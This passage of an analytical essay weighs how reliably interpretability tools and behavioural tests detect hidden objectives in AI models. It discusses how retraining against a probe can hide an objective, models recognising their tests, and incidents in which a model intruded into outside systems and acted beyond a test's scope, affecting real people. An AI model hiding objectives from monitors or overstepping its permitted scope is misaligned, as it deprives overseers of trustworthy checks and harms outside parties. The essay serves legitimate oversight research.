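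Each new model or training method requires a new set of affected and clean models for testing the tool. A different method could produce objectives in a different way, so the old test models would no longer represent the real cases, even if the tool still found every affected one.

The most demanding case is training that uses the tool's output. Suppose the tool raises an alarm, and the laboratory repeatedly retrains the model and reruns the tool until the result is clean. On an affected model, each round has a 30% chance of removing the objective, a 20% chance of hiding it from the tool, and a 50% chance of doing neither. By the time the alarm stops, the objective is gone in 60% of affected models and hidden in 40%. The risk was 25% after the first alarm, so it is about 10% after the final clean result. That is more than 20 times the 0.4% risk after a clean result on the first attempt, even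 though the team would report both results simply as clean.

This can happen even if nobody trains directly on a probe's score, because choosing among datasets or checkpoints by the probe's readings has a similar but weaker effect. Banning such use would go too far, since a laboratory gains nothing from readings it never acts on. It could instead keep one tool out of development and use it only for the final check, as researchers keep test data out of training. That tool would also need to be tested on new affected models, because the old ones did not go through training that might hide an objective.

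A model's clearance can also become outdated after release, even without retraining. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* warns that misalignment may spread between running copies of a model, and predicts that this risk will grow as companies give models persistent memory, access to more of the company's shared context, and continual learning. An analysis of the weights and test transcripts before release would not cover what a model's memory contains three months later. Adding memory to a deployed model should therefore require new tests.

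### Anthropic's case that unknown misalignment is unlikely

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues publicly and in detail from evidence of this kind to a level of risk. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal system called Model 2. One of its central claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. Misalignment is "severe" if it could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company, and "pervasive" if it affects a wide range of inputs, so that it should show up in training or testing.

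Four arguments support the claim:

- Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no such misalignment. Anthropic considers it unlikely in the new models for that reason.
- When Anthropic deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, their behaviour was not subtle. It considers this evidence that such misalignment is somewhat unlikely.
- Anthropic thinks it somewhat unlikely that its actual training processes produced the problem.
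- The alignment assessment found no sign of it, which Anthropic thinks makes it unlikely.

The first three depend mainly on training history and observed behaviour. Interpretability mainly helps with the fourth, because it helps Anthropic judge whether the model recognised its tests. Its role was similar in February, when Anthropic gave "exploratory interpretability investigations" about a page of its earlier risk report, alongside model organism exercises and tests of sabotage. Without readings of the model's internals, most of the August argument would remain, but Anthropic would have a weaker answer to the concern that the model recognised its tests.

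Interpretability therefore supports the behavioural tests and is not an independent search for hidden objectives. Such a reading can help clear a model for release, as in the earlier case of Claude Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools found unspoken suspicion of testing in about 29% of transcripts from that model's tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes on the model's system card, Anthropic considered this rate low enough, together with other evidence, to believe it understood the model's behaviour in edge cases reasonably well. But if the tools detected only half of the suspicious transcripts and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 58%.

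#### The assumption the arguments share

Combining "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" into "very unlikely" works best if the four arguments can fail independently. Suppose each argument is a check that a severely misaligned model would pass 30% of the time. If the checks are independent, such a model passes all four 0.8% of the time. But if 5% of severely misaligned models conceal their misalignment well enough to pass every check, and the rest pass at the earlier rate, the combined figure rises to 5.8%, about seven times as much.

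Anthropic addresses this possibility in its first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence). As thezvi notes, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The evidence is that the models are poor at reasoning without writing it down and at hiding what they are doing. thezvi objects that a model with covert capabilities might recognise the tests that produced this evidence, but finds some reassurance in the results from natural language autoencoders. So interpretability may matter more to this claim than its small share of the argument suggests.

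thezvi also objects that Anthropic failed to notice real incidents at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three intrusions into outside systems, but missed a set of transcripts with internet access that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents again and nothing of similar severity. That is encouraging, but finding all four known cases is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%.

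Later evidence about Mythos 5 also bears on the August report, which Anthropic published before reviewing the transcripts of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model took actions outside the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. This test deliberately allowed internet access, so the misconfiguration behind the four earlier incidents can't explain these actions.

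This doesn't refute the claim about pervasive misalignment, since a model can act recklessly in a hacking exercise and behave well elsewhere, but it does weaken the inference that misbehaviour was absent because none was seen. Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviours, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking challenge that has no permitted solution.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already raised its overall rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it was uncertain. This was a sensible use of weak evidence, though words such as "low" make it hard to tell how much any one reading changed the estimate.

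The claim Anthropic argues most confidently may not cover the laboratory's hidden objective, because that objective affects behavior only when the model has the password to a live server, which makes it context-dependent. Anthropic calls the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment "low", but is less confident in that conclusion. thezvi objects that the relevant context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, in which case ordinary tests would give no warning.

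### Amodei and Nanda on reliability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for using interpretability to help decide releases in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He compared the long-term aim to a brain scan that would have a high probability of revealing problems such as deception or power-seeking. He also likened ordinary alignment training to a training set and interpretability to a test set, which would independently check whether the training had worked. He therefore advised being very hesitant to train models on interpretability outputs, since this would destroy the check's independence. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

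Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied the next month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, arguing that current approaches, white-box or black-box, are unlikely to reach high reliability. Existing tools leave part of a model's computation unexplained, and researchers can't easily show that the unexplained part contains nothing important. A capable model might also learn to evade these tools. Nanda still recommended interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

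Nanda and Amodei agree that interpretability is useful but disagree about how low its miss rate can go. Nanda's position is compatible with using these tools for leads and alarms, and with even a weak tool having some value. If black-box tests find 60% of hidden objectives and an interpretability tool finds 22% of the rest, the undetected share falls from 40% to about 31%. Amodei's brain scan would need to leave a much smaller share undetected, since its purpose is to catch what other methods miss.

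In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that understanding a model's internals could in principle help predict its behaviour in situations that can't be tested directly. This is a good reason to develop the tools, but it doesn't establish how often they succeed. Nanda's later paper with Smith and Chughtai found that reliably labelled examples of deception are lacking. Without them, nobody can measure how often a tool misses deception, which makes the disagreement harder to settle.

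On present evidence, Nanda has the stronger case about clearances. None of the auditing games has established a low miss rate on realistic models, and those that came closest to realistic planting had some of the worst results. Amodei's advice to keep the check independent holds either way, because training a model on a weak tool's output would make the tool even weaker.

### What laws, frameworks and auditors require

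The main rules for frontier models do not specifically require a laboratory to validate an interpretability tool before citing it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing. Under the accompanying voluntary code of practice, evaluations should be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. A regulator could reasonably apply those standards to a deception probe, but the code sets no error rate for one. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but largely lets them choose their methods.

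Anthropic's framework comes closer. thezvi quotes its plan for alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" and for adversarial exercises to test its auditing methods. Anthropic intends to have these in place by the time its models reach a set threshold for automating AI research. Adversarial testing is the right idea, and could include auditing games like those described earlier. But the plan sets no acceptable miss rate, so almost any result could satisfy it.

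Outside review does not yet fill the gap. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect the terms of future reviews to be different. Reviewers with this level of access can judge whether an argument is sound, but they can't discover that a tool misses 78% of hidden objectives. An auditor would have to supply the affected and clean models for a blind auditing game and score the laboratory's answers to find that out.
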